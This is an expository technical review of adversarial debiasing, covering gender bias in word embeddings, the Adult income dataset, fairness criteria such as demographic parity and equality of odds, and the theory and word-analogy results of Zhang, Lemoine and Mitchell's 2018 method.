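# Adversarial Debiasing of Word Embeddings and Income Prediction: What the Early Results Show

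## Word embeddings, census records and the meanings of "bias"

Adversarial debiasing trains a machine-learning model so that its output depends as little as possible on a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race that should not influence the result. It trains two models together: a predictor, which does the main task, and an adversary, which is trained to predict the protected attribute from the predictor's output. The training procedure adjusts the predictor so that it still does its task well while the adversary's predictions become less accurate.

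*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), the best-known early study of the method, tested it on two quite different problems: completing word analogies without gender stereotypes, and predicting from US survey records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Critics of adversarial training argue that it conceals bias instead of removing it. Much of that disagreement depends on what each side counts as bias, and the two experiments use the word in different senses.

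### How a word embedding completes an analogy

A representation is the list of numbers that a model computes for an input and uses in its later steps. A word embedding is a representation of a word, learned from the words it appears near in text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described two ways of learning word embeddings. The first trains a model to predict a word from its neighbours. The second, called skip-gram, trains a model to predict the neighbours from the word.

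Skip-gram gives every word w a vector v(w), and a second vector u(w) for its role as somebody else's neighbour. In the basic version, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, set out, the probability of finding the word c near the word w is

p(c | w) = exp(u(c) · v(w)) / Σ exp(u(c′) · v(w)),

where the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the sum runs over every word c′ in the vocabulary. Training goes through a large body of text and shifts the vectors so that the neighbours that really occur become more probable. Words that keep similar company, such as "France" and "Italy", end up with similar vectors, although nobody has told the model what a country is.

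The differences between vectors turn out to be informative too. Take the puzzle "man is to woman as king is to what?" and call the three given vectors x₁, x₂ and x₃. The standard method computes

v = x₂ + x₃ − x₁,

that is, "woman" plus "king" minus "man", and then searches the vocabulary for the word whose vector points most nearly the same way as v. The measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In this case the search finds "queen". The 2013 test set holds 8,869 questions about meaning (capitals, currencies, family terms) and 10,675 about grammar, and Zhang and colleagues took the analogies for their own experiment from it.

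### Stereotyped completions and the gender direction

The same arithmetic also produces sexist answers. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a public embedding trained on Google News that represents each of three million words and phrases with 300 numbers. It produced the analogy in the paper's title and also completed "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse".

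To get beyond hand-picked examples, they had a program generate the word pairs. It scored each pair by how close the difference between its two words was to being parallel to the difference between "she" and "he", and kept only pairs whose words lay fairly close together. Ten US crowd workers then judged each of 150 analogies. For 72 of the analogies, at least five workers gave a rating of gender-appropriate (queen–king, waitress–waiter), and for 29, at least five gave a rating of stereotyped (nurse–surgeon, sewing–carpentry).

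Single analogies are weak evidence, however, because the usual code excludes the three input words from the possible answers. It can therefore never return "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", whatever the vectors are. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed that rule in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, the standard formula returned "doctor" instead of "gynecologist" or "nurse", and "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker". These answers don't show that the embedding is unbiased, because without the rule the formula also completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "king", and its accuracy on the general test set drops from 74% to 21%. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases but object to using analogies to find them.

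Bolukbasi and colleagues also had evidence that did not depend on the search rule. They measured how far each occupation word lies toward "she" or "he". These positions correlated with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupations are (a rank correlation of 0.51). "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" extreme, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" extreme. The occupations fell in much the same order in a second embedding, built with a different algorithm from different text (a rank correlation of 0.81 with the first).

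One pair of words is a noisy guide to gender, since "man" can also mean mankind or serve as a verb, so they used ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. They subtracted one vector from the other in each pair and computed the principal components of the ten differences, which are the directions that account for most of the variation among them. The first component, which accounted for far more variation than any other, is the gender direction, a vector g of length 1.

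Any word vector w is the sum of a part along the gender direction, (w · g)g, and a remainder perpendicular to it. Bolukbasi and colleagues call it direct bias when a word that should be neutral has a sizeable part along g. Across 327 occupations, the absolute value of the cosine with g averaged 0.08, where 0 means no gender component and 1 means nothing else. Indirect bias is the contribution of gender to the similarity between two neutral words. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure the gender component accounts for 67% of its similarity to "softball". To reduce bias, they subtracted the part along g from every neutral word, but other researchers dispute how much gender information remains. Zhang and colleagues used the same direction without this subtraction. Because a word has no recorded sex, they used the part of the correct answer that lies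 along g as the protected attribute.

### What the Adult records contain

The data for the income experiment includes each person's sex. Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi, then at the computer company Silicon Graphics, prepared the dataset and donated it in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of test data. The dataset, *Adult* (1996), has 48,842 records with 14 features each, and the task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. Its documentation gives the source as the "1994 Census database", which is imprecise because the records come from the Current Population Survey, which the Census Bureau runs separately from the population census. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), each record describes a person who answered the March 1994 survey, and Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the records to the survey's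 annual supplement.

The features are age, type of employer, education (as both a label and a number), marital status, occupation, relationship, race, sex, capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours, native country, and a statistical weight for how many people the record represents. Zhang and colleagues discarded the weight and used the rest.

The Adult records differ from CVs in several ways. They include education, occupation and type of employer, which a CV would state or imply, but also capital gains and a field whose possible values include "Husband" and "Wife", which a CV would leave out. They have no job history, named employers or free text, which make up most of a CV. Nobody in the dataset was applying for anything, and the outcome is a survey answer about income, not a recruiter's decision.

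Few people in the data earn more than $50,000, and far fewer women than men do. In 1994 the median US income was $26,000, and $50,000 was the 76th percentile overall but the 89th among women. This is one of Ding and colleagues' reasons for wanting to replace the benchmark. The share of a group that truly has an outcome is called its base rate. In Zhang and colleagues' test records, the base rate for earning more than $50,000 was 30.0% among men (3,256 of 10,860) and 10.9% among women (590 of 5,421). *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives 16.5% for women, but its other figures imply about 11%.

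### Why deleting the sex column fails

If the column for sex is deleted before training, sex can still be predicted from other columns. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this deletion "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because of redundant encodings, their term for other features that predict the protected attribute. In Adult, the relationship column still shows the sex of every husband and wife, as *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) points out. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a paper from the lending company Upstart, applied a test that flags a column when any one of its values is concentrated in a single group. The test flagged "Husband" for men and "Wife" for women.

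In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) trained three kinds of model on Adult with and without the sex column. Removing the column hardly changed the models' accuracy or the ratio between the shares of women and of men predicted to be high earners. They also tried a test that French courts accept as proof of discrimination, which involves changing only a person's sex and seeing whether the decision changes. The test detected no discrimination, because the other columns still carried information about sex.

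One could also delete the relationship column, then marital status, and so on, but Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) warn in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* that removing every correlated feature might drastically reduce the usefulness of the data. A toy example from Zhang and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. Each person belongs to group 0 or group 1. A hidden quantity v varies around 0 in the first group and around 1 in the second, and the outcome depends on v. The model receives the group and a noisy measurement u of v. If the group is deleted, u still averages 0 in one group and 1 in the other, so any rule that favours high values of u favours group 1. Deleting u as well would leave the model with no inputs.

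### Equal outputs and equal error rates

If deleting inputs does not work, one can set a condition on the results instead. The true label is Y (1 for a high income, 0 otherwise), the prediction is Ŷ and the protected attribute is Z.

Demographic parity requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the protected attribute:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1).

Equality of odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed under the name "equalized odds", requires the same independence among people with the same true label:

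P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Equality of opportunity applies the equality of odds requirement only to cases where y = 1, the favourable outcome. High earners must have the same chance of a correct prediction in both groups, but there is no requirement for low earners.

Zhang and colleagues' definition of equality of odds contains a misprint. As worded, it requires independence given the prediction Ŷ, a condition every predictor meets because the prediction cannot vary once it is fixed. They mean independence given the true label Y, as in the formula directly beneath the definition.

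An invented example with 100 men and 100 women separates the criteria:

| Group | Truly high earners | Of these, predicted high | Truly low earners | Of these, predicted high | All predicted high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 | 30 (75%) | 60 | 6 (10%) | 36 (36%) |
| Women | 20 | 15 (75%) | 80 | 8 (10%) | 23 (23%) |

The model finds 75% of the high earners in each group and wrongly predicts a high income for 10% of the low earners in each group, so it satisfies equality of odds and therefore equality of opportunity. It fails demographic parity because it predicts a high income for 36% of men and 23% of women. To reach parity without changing the men's results, it would have to predict a high income for 13 more women. If all 13 were low earners, the model would still satisfy equality of opportunity, but its predictions would be wrong for 21 of the 80 low-earning women. That is about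 26%, compared with 10% for men, so the model would no longer satisfy equality of odds.

Improving the model cannot remove this conflict. Under equality of odds, both groups have the same true positive rate t (75% here) and the same false positive rate f (10%). A group with base rate b then receives high predictions at the rate tb + f(1 − b), and the gap between the groups is (t − f) times the difference in their base rates. In the table, this is 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13. The gap closes only if the base rates are equal or if t equals f, which would make the predictions uninformative about income. In Adult, the base rates differ by 19 percentage points.

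Demographic parity constrains the predictions themselves, so it works even when other features redundantly encode the protected attribute. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) acknowledges this advantage but argues that parity is inadequate as a definition of fairness. Hardt and colleagues object that parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ, and that it allows a lender to pick qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other as long as the percentages match. Equality of odds always allows the perfect predictor because it treats the recorded labels as correct, which means it also accepts any unfairness that went into producing them.

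### A representation without the attribute

Both criteria concern a model's outputs. A more ambitious aim is a representation from which nobody can recover the protected attribute. Beutel and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, pursued this by attaching the adversary to a neural network's hidden layer instead of its output. They remark that making the attribute unrecoverable appears to be a stronger condition than equal outcomes, if training enforces it exactly.

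Removing all information about sex from a representation is a stronger condition than demographic parity. If the representation holds no such information, nothing computed from it alone can hold any either, so every possible use satisfies demographic parity. But a model can satisfy demographic parity without meeting the stronger condition. It could predict high incomes for exactly 30% of men and 30% of women while its hidden numbers still encode each person's sex, which a second program could then read and use. To check for this, researchers train a new classifier, called an attacker, to predict sex from the finished representation. Leakage is the amount by which the attacker's accuracy exceeds chance.

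A clean representation does not equalize error rates either. It forces outputs to be equal across groups. When base rates differ between groups, as they do in data like Adult, no predictor that does better than chance can have both equal outputs and equality of odds, so none can meet all three aims.

Zhang and colleagues chose equality of odds for the income experiment, where the adversary receives the prediction together with the true label. It is less clear which definition of fairness fits the word experiment, because its output is a word vector, which is both the answer to an analogy and a representation that other programs could reuse. If one adversary fails to guess gender from that vector, another might still succeed, yet Zhang and colleagues describe the result as "embeddings that have the semantics of the protected variable removed".

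## The case that an adversary can train bias out

Zhang and colleagues attached their adversary to the predictor's output, whereas earlier designs attached it to a representation inside the model.

### An adversary that reads the representation

*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) describes a system meant to convert people's records into a representation that still predicts an outcome but no longer reveals a protected attribute. The system has four neural networks. An encoder turns a record X into a representation R. From R alone, a predictor estimates the outcome Y, a decoder reconstructs the record, and an adversary estimates the protected attribute Z.

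The predictor, the decoder and the adversary each have a loss, a number that measures how bad their estimates are. The adversary, for example, gives each person a probability of belonging to each group, and its loss L_A is the average of −log of the probability it gave to the correct group. With L_P for the predictor's loss and L_D for the decoder's, the combined objective is

L = γL_P + δL_D − βL_A,

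where the researchers choose the constants γ, δ and β. Training adjusts the encoder, predictor and decoder to make L smaller. It adjusts the adversary to make L larger, which amounts to making L_A smaller. Because of the minus sign, the encoder can also reduce L by making the adversary's estimates worse. On its own, that last term would have a useless solution, in which the encoder gives everybody the same representation. The other two terms penalize this, since R must retain information about the outcome and the record.

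Testing R with an adversary bears on fair decisions because an adversary can copy a classifier. In the invented example above, a model predicted a high income for 36 of 100 men and 23 of 100 women. An adversary that guessed "man" for each high prediction and "woman" for each low one would be right about 113 of the 200 people. So if no adversary of a given kind can beat chance from R, no classifier of that kind can treat the two groups differently on average. Edwards and Storkey prove that the gap between the groups' rates of high predictions cannot exceed the largest gap that any classifier in the adversary's class could produce. This bound covers only classifiers in that class.

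Cleaning the representation instead of a single set of decisions lets other people reuse it for new tasks. It also lets one party take responsibility for making the representation fair while another builds the most accurate model it can. On Adult, the method gave a better balance of accuracy and demographic parity than an earlier clustering approach, at every weighting of the two that Edwards and Storkey tried. They also used an adversary to remove printed text from photographs of faces. The training set contained photographs with and without text, but no labelled pairs showing what a given face should look like once the text was gone.

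In principle, the adversary should reach its best performance before each change to the encoder. Edwards and Storkey considered that unrealistic, so they alternated, updating the adversary on one batch of records and the other networks on the next. They call this a heuristic and offer no proof that it converges. The encoder gets only weak guidance from an adversary that is too good and misleading guidance from one that is too poor. They sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and pausing the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%.

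### Gradient reversal

Edwards and Storkey took inspiration from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), which showed how to train a model and its adversary in a single pass. Ganin and colleagues designed the method to help a model trained on one kind of data, such as film reviews, work on another, such as book reviews, rather than to make it fair. Their adversary therefore guessed which collection an example came from.

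The method changes how a network uses its gradients. A gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight in the network increases, and ordinary training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The software computes gradients by backpropagation, which starts at the loss and works backwards through the layers. Ganin and colleagues insert an extra layer between the representation and the adversary. One training step then runs as follows.

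1. The encoder computes the representation. The predictor receives it directly, and the adversary receives it through the extra layer, which leaves it unchanged.
2. The software computes the task loss L_P and the adversary's loss L_A.
3. Working backwards from L_A, it updates the adversary's weights in the ordinary way, so the adversary improves.
4. When the gradient of L_A reaches the extra layer on its way back to the encoder, the layer multiplies it by −1.
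5. The encoder's weights θ receive the task gradient and the reversed gradient together and move by

θ ← θ − μ(∂L_P/∂θ − λ ∂L_A/∂θ),

where μ is the step size and λ sets the importance of the adversary.

Suppose raising one encoder weight would lower the task loss at a rate of 2 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 3, so the gradients are −2 and −3. Without the reversal they add to −5, so the weight rises and the protected attribute becomes easier to read from the representation. With the reversal and λ = 1, the sum is −2 + 3 = 1, so the weight falls, which raises the task loss. With λ = 0.5, the sum is −0.5, so the weight still rises, but more slowly than without the reversal.

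Beutel and colleagues applied this layer to fairness and noticed that the adversary's training data determines which definition of fairness the method promotes. The encoder must hide everyone's sex if the adversary is trained on records of all kinds, which leads to demographic parity, but only high earners' sex if the adversary is trained on high earners alone, which leads to equality of opportunity.

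### Moving the adversary to the output

Zhang and colleagues gave their adversary the predictor's output Ŷ and nothing from inside the model. Here Ŷ is the predicted probability, because a yes-or-no decision jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only Ŷ.

For equality of odds, the adversary receives the prediction Ŷ and the true label Y. Most high earners in Adult are men, so the adversary can infer something about a person's sex from Y alone, whatever the predictor does. Its loss can fall further only if Ŷ contains information about sex that Y does not. Equality of odds forbids this extra information, which is all the predictor can remove.

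In *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018) described this as the only existing work with an adversary on the output layer. They overlooked *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, in which Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016) had done the same in particle physics. Louppe and colleagues' classifier had to identify unusual jets of particles without its scores depending on how many other collisions happened at the same moment. In simulated data, a moderate λ reduced classification accuracy but raised the expected statistical significance of a search for new particles from about 7 to about 7.8. A very large λ lowered the significance again. Louppe and colleagues stressed that the adversary needed only the classifier's one-number score, and that removing the dependence from an intermediate representation was possible but unnecessary.

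Whether the adversary needs to read the model's representation, rather than just its output, depends on who will use the model. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) proved in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* that an optimal adversary needs only the output to expose any gap between the groups in that output. An adversary that reads the representation can do everything an output adversary can, since the output is computed from the representation, and it can also look for information that the present output does not use. Its failure therefore also limits how unfair any classifier later built on that representation can be.

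They checked this on the insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with being over 70 as the protected attribute. After training several models, they froze the representations and trained ordinary classifiers on ten new tasks, such as predicting claims for particular conditions. The representation adversary gave the smallest differences in error rates on seven of the ten. An attacker could identify the age group with 78.7% accuracy both with no fairness measure and with an output adversary, and with 76.1% accuracy with a representation adversary. Always guessing the larger group would give about 74%, so the representation adversary removed a little over half of the leakage. The output adversary did make the two groups' representations more alike on a second measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, which is a statistical distance between two sets of data. It reduced this distance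 from 0.011 to 0.000034, close to the 0.000027 reached with the representation adversary, but did not lower the attacker's accuracy.

An adversary on a model's output is easier to train than one on a hidden layer. Wadsworth and colleagues tried both in a model that predicts reoffending from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. The hidden-layer adversary was less stable and needed more tuning, and they found the output adversary just as powerful. The output adversary reduced the difference between the shares of Black and white people labelled high-risk from 21 percentage points to 2, and the difference in false negative rates from 27 points to 2, while accuracy stayed at 70%. The output was the right place for the adversary because they were concerned with the decisions of one model.

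### The weight update, term by term

Plain gradient reversal subtracts one gradient from another, and Zhang and colleagues thought this insufficient. Let W be the predictor's weights, p the gradient of the task loss L_P with respect to W, and a the gradient of the adversary's loss L_A with respect to the same weights. Their rule moves W a small step in the direction opposite to

p − proj_a p − αa,

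where α is an adjustable constant and

proj_a p = (p · a / a · a) a

is the part of p that lies along a. Subtracting it is the same operation as subtracting the part of a word vector that lies along the gender direction.

A made-up example with two weights shows what each term contributes. Take p = (2, 1), a = (1, 0) and α = 0.25. A small step of size η changes a loss by the dot product of the loss's gradient with the step.

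| Direction used | Change in task loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|
| p − proj_a p − αa (full rule) | −0.5η | +0.25η |
| p − αa (no projection) | −4.5η | −1.75η |
| p − proj_a p (no final term) | −1η | 0 |
| −αa (no task gradient) | +0.5η | +0.25η |

Without the projection, the task improves fastest, but the adversary improves too, because in this case the change that most helps the task also makes the protected attribute easier to predict. Subtracting αa is too weak to compensate. A larger α would be enough here, but no fixed α is large enough for every pair of gradients. The projection removes the conflict by deleting the part of the task gradient that affects the adversary.

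Without the final term, the adversary's loss stays constant to a first approximation, so training never reduces the information already in the output. Zhang and colleagues also expect errors in the gradients, which are estimated from random batches of data, to end up helping the adversary. Without the task gradient, nothing in training pushes the predictor to be accurate, and giving the same output for every input would work as well as anything else.

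For a small step, the full rule raises the adversary's loss by ηα|a|², whatever the task gradient is. The rule also reduces accuracy, sometimes needlessly. The projection removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient, even when following it would both improve the task and raise the adversary's loss.

The rule also differs from gradient reversal in where training can stop. Under plain subtraction, the update is zero whenever p = αa. The two gradients then balance, and the adversary may still be extracting information that the predictor finds too valuable to give up. In the full rule, p − proj_a p is perpendicular to a, so by Pythagoras the squared length of the update is

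|p − proj_a p|² + α²|a|².

A sum of squares is zero only if each term is zero. So when α is above zero, if the update shrinks to zero, the adversary's gradient a must too, and no such compromise is possible.

When a = 0, its direction is undefined, so Zhang and colleagues set the projection to zero, and the rule applies the whole task gradient. If fairness reduces accuracy, the task gradient is not zero at the fair solution, and the next step moves the weights away from it. The weights can approach such a solution but cannot stay there unless the steps shrink. In the income experiment, Zhang and colleagues let α grow as √t, where t is the step number, and made the predictor's step size proportional to 1/t, so the product of the two still went to zero.

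### A toy problem with a known answer

The toy problem described earlier shows what such training produces. The model receives a person's group r and u, a noisy measurement of the hidden quantity v. The two groups are equally likely, v is normally distributed with mean r and variance 1, and u is v plus noise of variance 1. The outcome is 1 if a second, equally noisy measurement of v is positive.

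An ordinary logistic regression learns approximately

σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

converts any number into a probability. The equal weights are reasonable, since the best estimate of v lies halfway between the person's own measurement u and the group average r. Group 1 really does have the outcome more often, 76% of the time compared with 50% in group 0. If the model predicts the outcome whenever its probability exceeds one half, it does so for 92% of group 1 and 50% of group 0.

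When Zhang and colleagues added an adversary that tries to predict r from the output, the model became approximately

σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6) = σ(0.6(u − r) + 0.6).

The weight on r is now negative. The measurement u is 1 higher on average in group 1, and subtracting r cancels this exactly. The difference u − r is a person's position relative to their own group, and it follows the same distribution in both groups, with mean 0 and variance 2. The output is therefore independent of r, and the model predicts the outcome for 76% of each group.

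The method works here, but the debiased model still uses the protected attribute. For two people with the same measurement, u = 1, it predicts 77% for the one in group 0 and 65% for the one in group 1. The ordinary model predicted 67% and 80%. Demographic parity requires the debiased model to treat the groups differently in this example, but anyone who defines bias as treating identical measurements differently would still find the model biased, now in favor of group 0.

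This exact cancellation also requires access to r, the protected attribute. A logistic regression that receives only u can satisfy parity only by ignoring u and giving everyone the same prediction. Zhang and colleagues usually supply the protected attribute to the predictor, though they note that the method does not need it. Beutel and colleagues designed their method for services that lack access to a user's group at prediction time, so exact cancellation is not possible there.

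### What Zhang and colleagues prove

Proposition 1 concerns the point at which training stops. Suppose that the predictor's weights settle at W* and the adversary's at U*. Let W₀ be weights that make the predictor give everybody the same output, such as all zeros, and let U₀ be the best weights for an adversary that ignores the output. The proposition assumes that L_A is smooth, convex in the adversary's weights (it curves upward, like a bowl) and concave in the predictor's (it curves downward, like a dome). Its conclusion is

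L_A(W*, U*) = L_A(W*, U₀),

so the adversary does no better with the predictor's output than without it. The proof is a chain:

L_A(W*, U₀) ≥ L_A(W*, U*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U₀) = L_A(W*, U₀).

The adversary has stopped on a bowl-shaped loss, so no other weights do better than U* against W*, which gives the inequality on the left. The predictor has stopped too. Because the two parts of its update are perpendicular, both must be zero, so the adversary's gradient a is zero. On a dome-shaped surface a zero gradient marks the top, so the adversary's loss is at least as high with W* as with W₀. Against a constant output the adversary cannot do better than U₀, and since U₀ ignores the output, its loss is the same for W₀ and W*. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so every quantity in it is equal. Zhang and colleagues justify the middle step only by saying that the update would push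 the predictor toward W₀, and the perpendicularity argument makes the reason precise.

Proposition 2 uses entropy to connect an unsuccessful adversary to demographic parity. The entropy H(Z) measures the uncertainty about a person's group, and equals 1 bit for two groups of equal size. The conditional entropy H(Z | Ŷ) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the output. An optimal adversary predicts the true share of each group among people with a given output, so its loss is exactly H(Z | Ŷ). Knowing the output never increases the average uncertainty, and leaves it unchanged only if Z and Ŷ are independent. So if an optimal adversary still has a loss of H(Z), the output is independent of the group, which is the definition of demographic parity.

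Proposition 3 adapts the argument to equality of odds. The adversary also receives the true label, so the benchmark is H(Z | Y), the uncertainty about Z that remains when only the label is known. If an optimal adversary cannot get its loss below that, Ŷ and Z are independent among people with the same label.

The invented table of 100 men and 100 women illustrates both results. Without any information, the uncertainty about a person's sex is 1 bit. Knowing the true label reduces it to 0.965 bits. Also knowing the prediction doesn't reduce it further, because the error rates are the same for men and women, so the table satisfies equality of odds. Knowing only the prediction reduces the uncertainty to 0.985 bits, so the table fails demographic parity.

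The gap between the groups is 13 percentage points, yet even an optimal adversary has a loss only 1.5% below its maximum. Proposition 2 requires the adversary to fail completely, and outcomes can still differ considerably between groups when the loss is merely close to its maximum. Partly for such reasons, Madras and colleagues preferred a different adversarial objective, which averages the adversary's errors separately within each group. For an optimal adversary given yes-or-no outputs, this objective equals the parity gap, 0.13 in this example. They also constructed a case with groups of unequal size in which the logarithmic loss, unlike their objective, steers the adversary wrongly.

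None of the three propositions guarantees accuracy. A predictor that gives everybody the same output satisfies all their conclusions. Zhang and colleagues argue that the predictor should still perform well because training also reduces the task loss, but they do not prove it. Louppe and colleagues had already noted that their objective reaches its theoretical minimum only if some classifier is both as accurate as possible and independent of Z. If no such classifier exists, someone has to choose λ to trade off accuracy and independence. This is the case for demographic parity on Adult, because the base rates for men and women differ.

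### The conditions

Zhang and colleagues call their assumptions reasonable in their conclusion. In a footnote, they concede that most uses involving neural networks do not satisfy these assumptions, but say that any proof about such models needs assumptions of this kind.

The requirement of a bowl in one direction and a dome in the other fails even for very simple models. Suppose that the predictor outputs Ŷ = wX, the adversary estimates Z as uŶ, and both use squared error. Let X and Z have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and let the correct answer be X itself. At w = 1 and u = 0.5, the predictor makes no errors, so the task gradient is zero. The adversary's estimate is the best linear one available, and any small change to u or w would make it worse, so its gradient is also zero. Training that reaches this point stops there, even though the adversary's average squared error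 is 0.75, compared with 1 without using Ŷ. Proposition 1 does not apply because the adversary's loss, as a function of w, is a bowl instead of a dome.

Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019), in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, found that when an encoder learns a representation against an adversary, the optimization problem is neither convex nor smooth, even if the encoder, predictor and adversary are all linear. For the linear case, they derived an exact formula for the best encoder, which avoids training the models against each other. They note that with deep networks, even computing the best adversary for a given encoder is analytically infeasible.

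All this assumes that training converges. Zhang and colleagues call the method "hard to get right and often touchy" and say that wrong settings quickly lead to divergence. Louppe and colleagues did not prove convergence for the realistic case where the adversary takes only a limited number of steps between updates of the classifier. In *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021), Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training on small random batches of records. For the fairness term that Zhang and colleagues use, there is no straightforward way to make the gradient estimates from such batches correct on average. Lowy and colleagues replaced that term with a different measure of dependence and proved that training then converges to an approximate solution with batches of any size, even a single record.

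Propositions 2 and 3 also require an optimal adversary, one that extracts all the information about Z in the output. A high loss doesn't show that the adversary is optimal, because a poorly trained adversary also has a high loss. On the patient records that Madras and colleagues used, an attacker still beat chance by about two points after the model was trained against a representation adversary.

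### Linear adversaries

An adversary may also fall short because it can only learn certain functions. Zhang and colleagues point out that their argument still works for such an adversary, but with a weaker conclusion. If the adversary can only fit a straight line from Ŷ to Z, its complete failure to predict Z shows only that the two have no linear relationship.

A linear adversary can miss information about sex that a nonlinear one recovers completely. For example, a score might be 0 for every woman and either −1 or +1, with equal probability, for every man. The average is 0 in both groups and the correlation with sex is zero, so a linear adversary learns nothing, but an adversary that squares the score identifies everyone's sex without error. This cannot happen with a yes-or-no prediction and two groups, because zero correlation then implies independence. Zhang and colleagues accordingly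 suggest that a very simple adversary suffices when both variables are discrete, but leave open whether one suffices when the variables are continuous.

The linear guarantee is limited, but it is useful and easy to prove. In *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025), the adversary uses linear regression to predict a model's errors from a variable of interest. The total of the squared errors is the part the regression explains plus the unexplained part, which is the adversary's loss. If the total stays constant while the adversary's loss rises, the explained part must shrink, and with a single variable the slope moves closer to zero. The guarantee requires a constant total because a model could otherwise raise the adversary's loss by making larger errors everywhere.

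In the word-vector experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a linear adversary, and the output was a list of continuous numbers. Even if training had met every other condition, the propositions would have ruled out only a linear relationship between the debiased vector and the gender component of the correct answer.

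## The word-analogy experiment

Bolukbasi and colleagues' method subtracts the gender direction only from words that should be neutral, so someone has to decide which words those are. Zhang and colleagues objected that this takes a lot of human input, in particular a large list of gender-specific words, and instead trained a model to learn a correction from ordinary analogy questions.

### One learned vector

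The experiment used word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and its questions came from the 2013 test set often called the Google analogy set. For each question, the inputs are the vectors of the three given words, and the target y is the vector of the fourth. The protected attribute is the gender component of the answer, z = g · y, where g is the gender direction. A single gender direction gave reasonable results, so the researchers did not try adding more.

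The model computes the standard analogy vector v = x₂ + x₃ − x₁ and then outputs

ŷ = v − w(w · v).

The model learns only the vector w, which has as many entries as a word embedding. If w has length 1, the formula removes all of v's component along w, and if w is zero, it leaves v unchanged. The sign of w makes no difference, because w appears twice in the formula.

The adversary is just as simple: it learns one vector w₂ and guesses ẑ = w₂ · ŷ. It receives only the predictor's output, so the aim is demographic parity. Any predictor would satisfy equality of odds here, because the correct answer completely determines z.

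Training produces a transformation from the original embedding space to a new one and leaves the original word vectors unchanged. The "debiased embeddings" are the transformed vectors.

Without an adversary, training does not reward the model for deleting anything useful, so Zhang and colleagues expected w to be either zero or a direction that does not matter for analogies. With the adversary, they expected w to be close to g or −g. They report that adding the adversary raised w · g from 0.08 to 0.55 and the length of w from 0.82 to 0.96. They considered both expectations confirmed.

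### Completions of "he is to she as doctor is to"

The published evidence on the answers themselves is one question, with the nine best completions before and after debiasing.

| Rank | Before | Score | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nurse | 1.0121 | nurse | 0.7056 |
| 2 | nanny | 0.9035 | obstetrician | 0.6861 |
| 3 | fiancée | 0.8700 | pediatrician | 0.6447 |
| 4 | maid | 0.8674 | dentist | 0.6367 |
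| 5 | fiancé | 0.8617 | surgeon | 0.6303 |
| 6 | mother | 0.8612 | physician | 0.6254 |
| 7 | fiance | 0.8611 | cardiologist | 0.6088 |
| 8 | dentist | 0.8569 | pharmacist | 0.6081 |
| 9 | woman | 0.8564 | hospital | 0.5969 |

"Nurse" comes first in both lists. In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues explain that "nurse" is the nearest neighbour of "doctor" in these embeddings and that no amount of debiasing will change this. This is plausible, because if the output had no gender component, the step from "he" to "she" would contribute little and the search would return roughly whatever lies closest to "doctor". "Nurse" could therefore come first even if gender were completely removed, so the top answer to this question is a poor test of whether the method worked.

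Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed how much such neighbours matter in general. With the three given words allowed as answers, the standard formula returned the third word in 93% of cases. With them excluded, a program that ignored the first two words and simply returned the nearest neighbour of the third still got 70% of the plural questions right. "Doctor" is missing from both of Zhang and colleagues' lists, so they evidently left out the given words too. (Their footnote speaks of "nurse" in second position, perhaps because "doctor" was first.)

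The same effect weakens another piece of evidence. Zhang and colleagues report that the debiased model still completes "man is to woman as he is to" with "she". But "she" is probably a very close neighbour of "he", so a search that excludes "he" might return "she" without using gender information.

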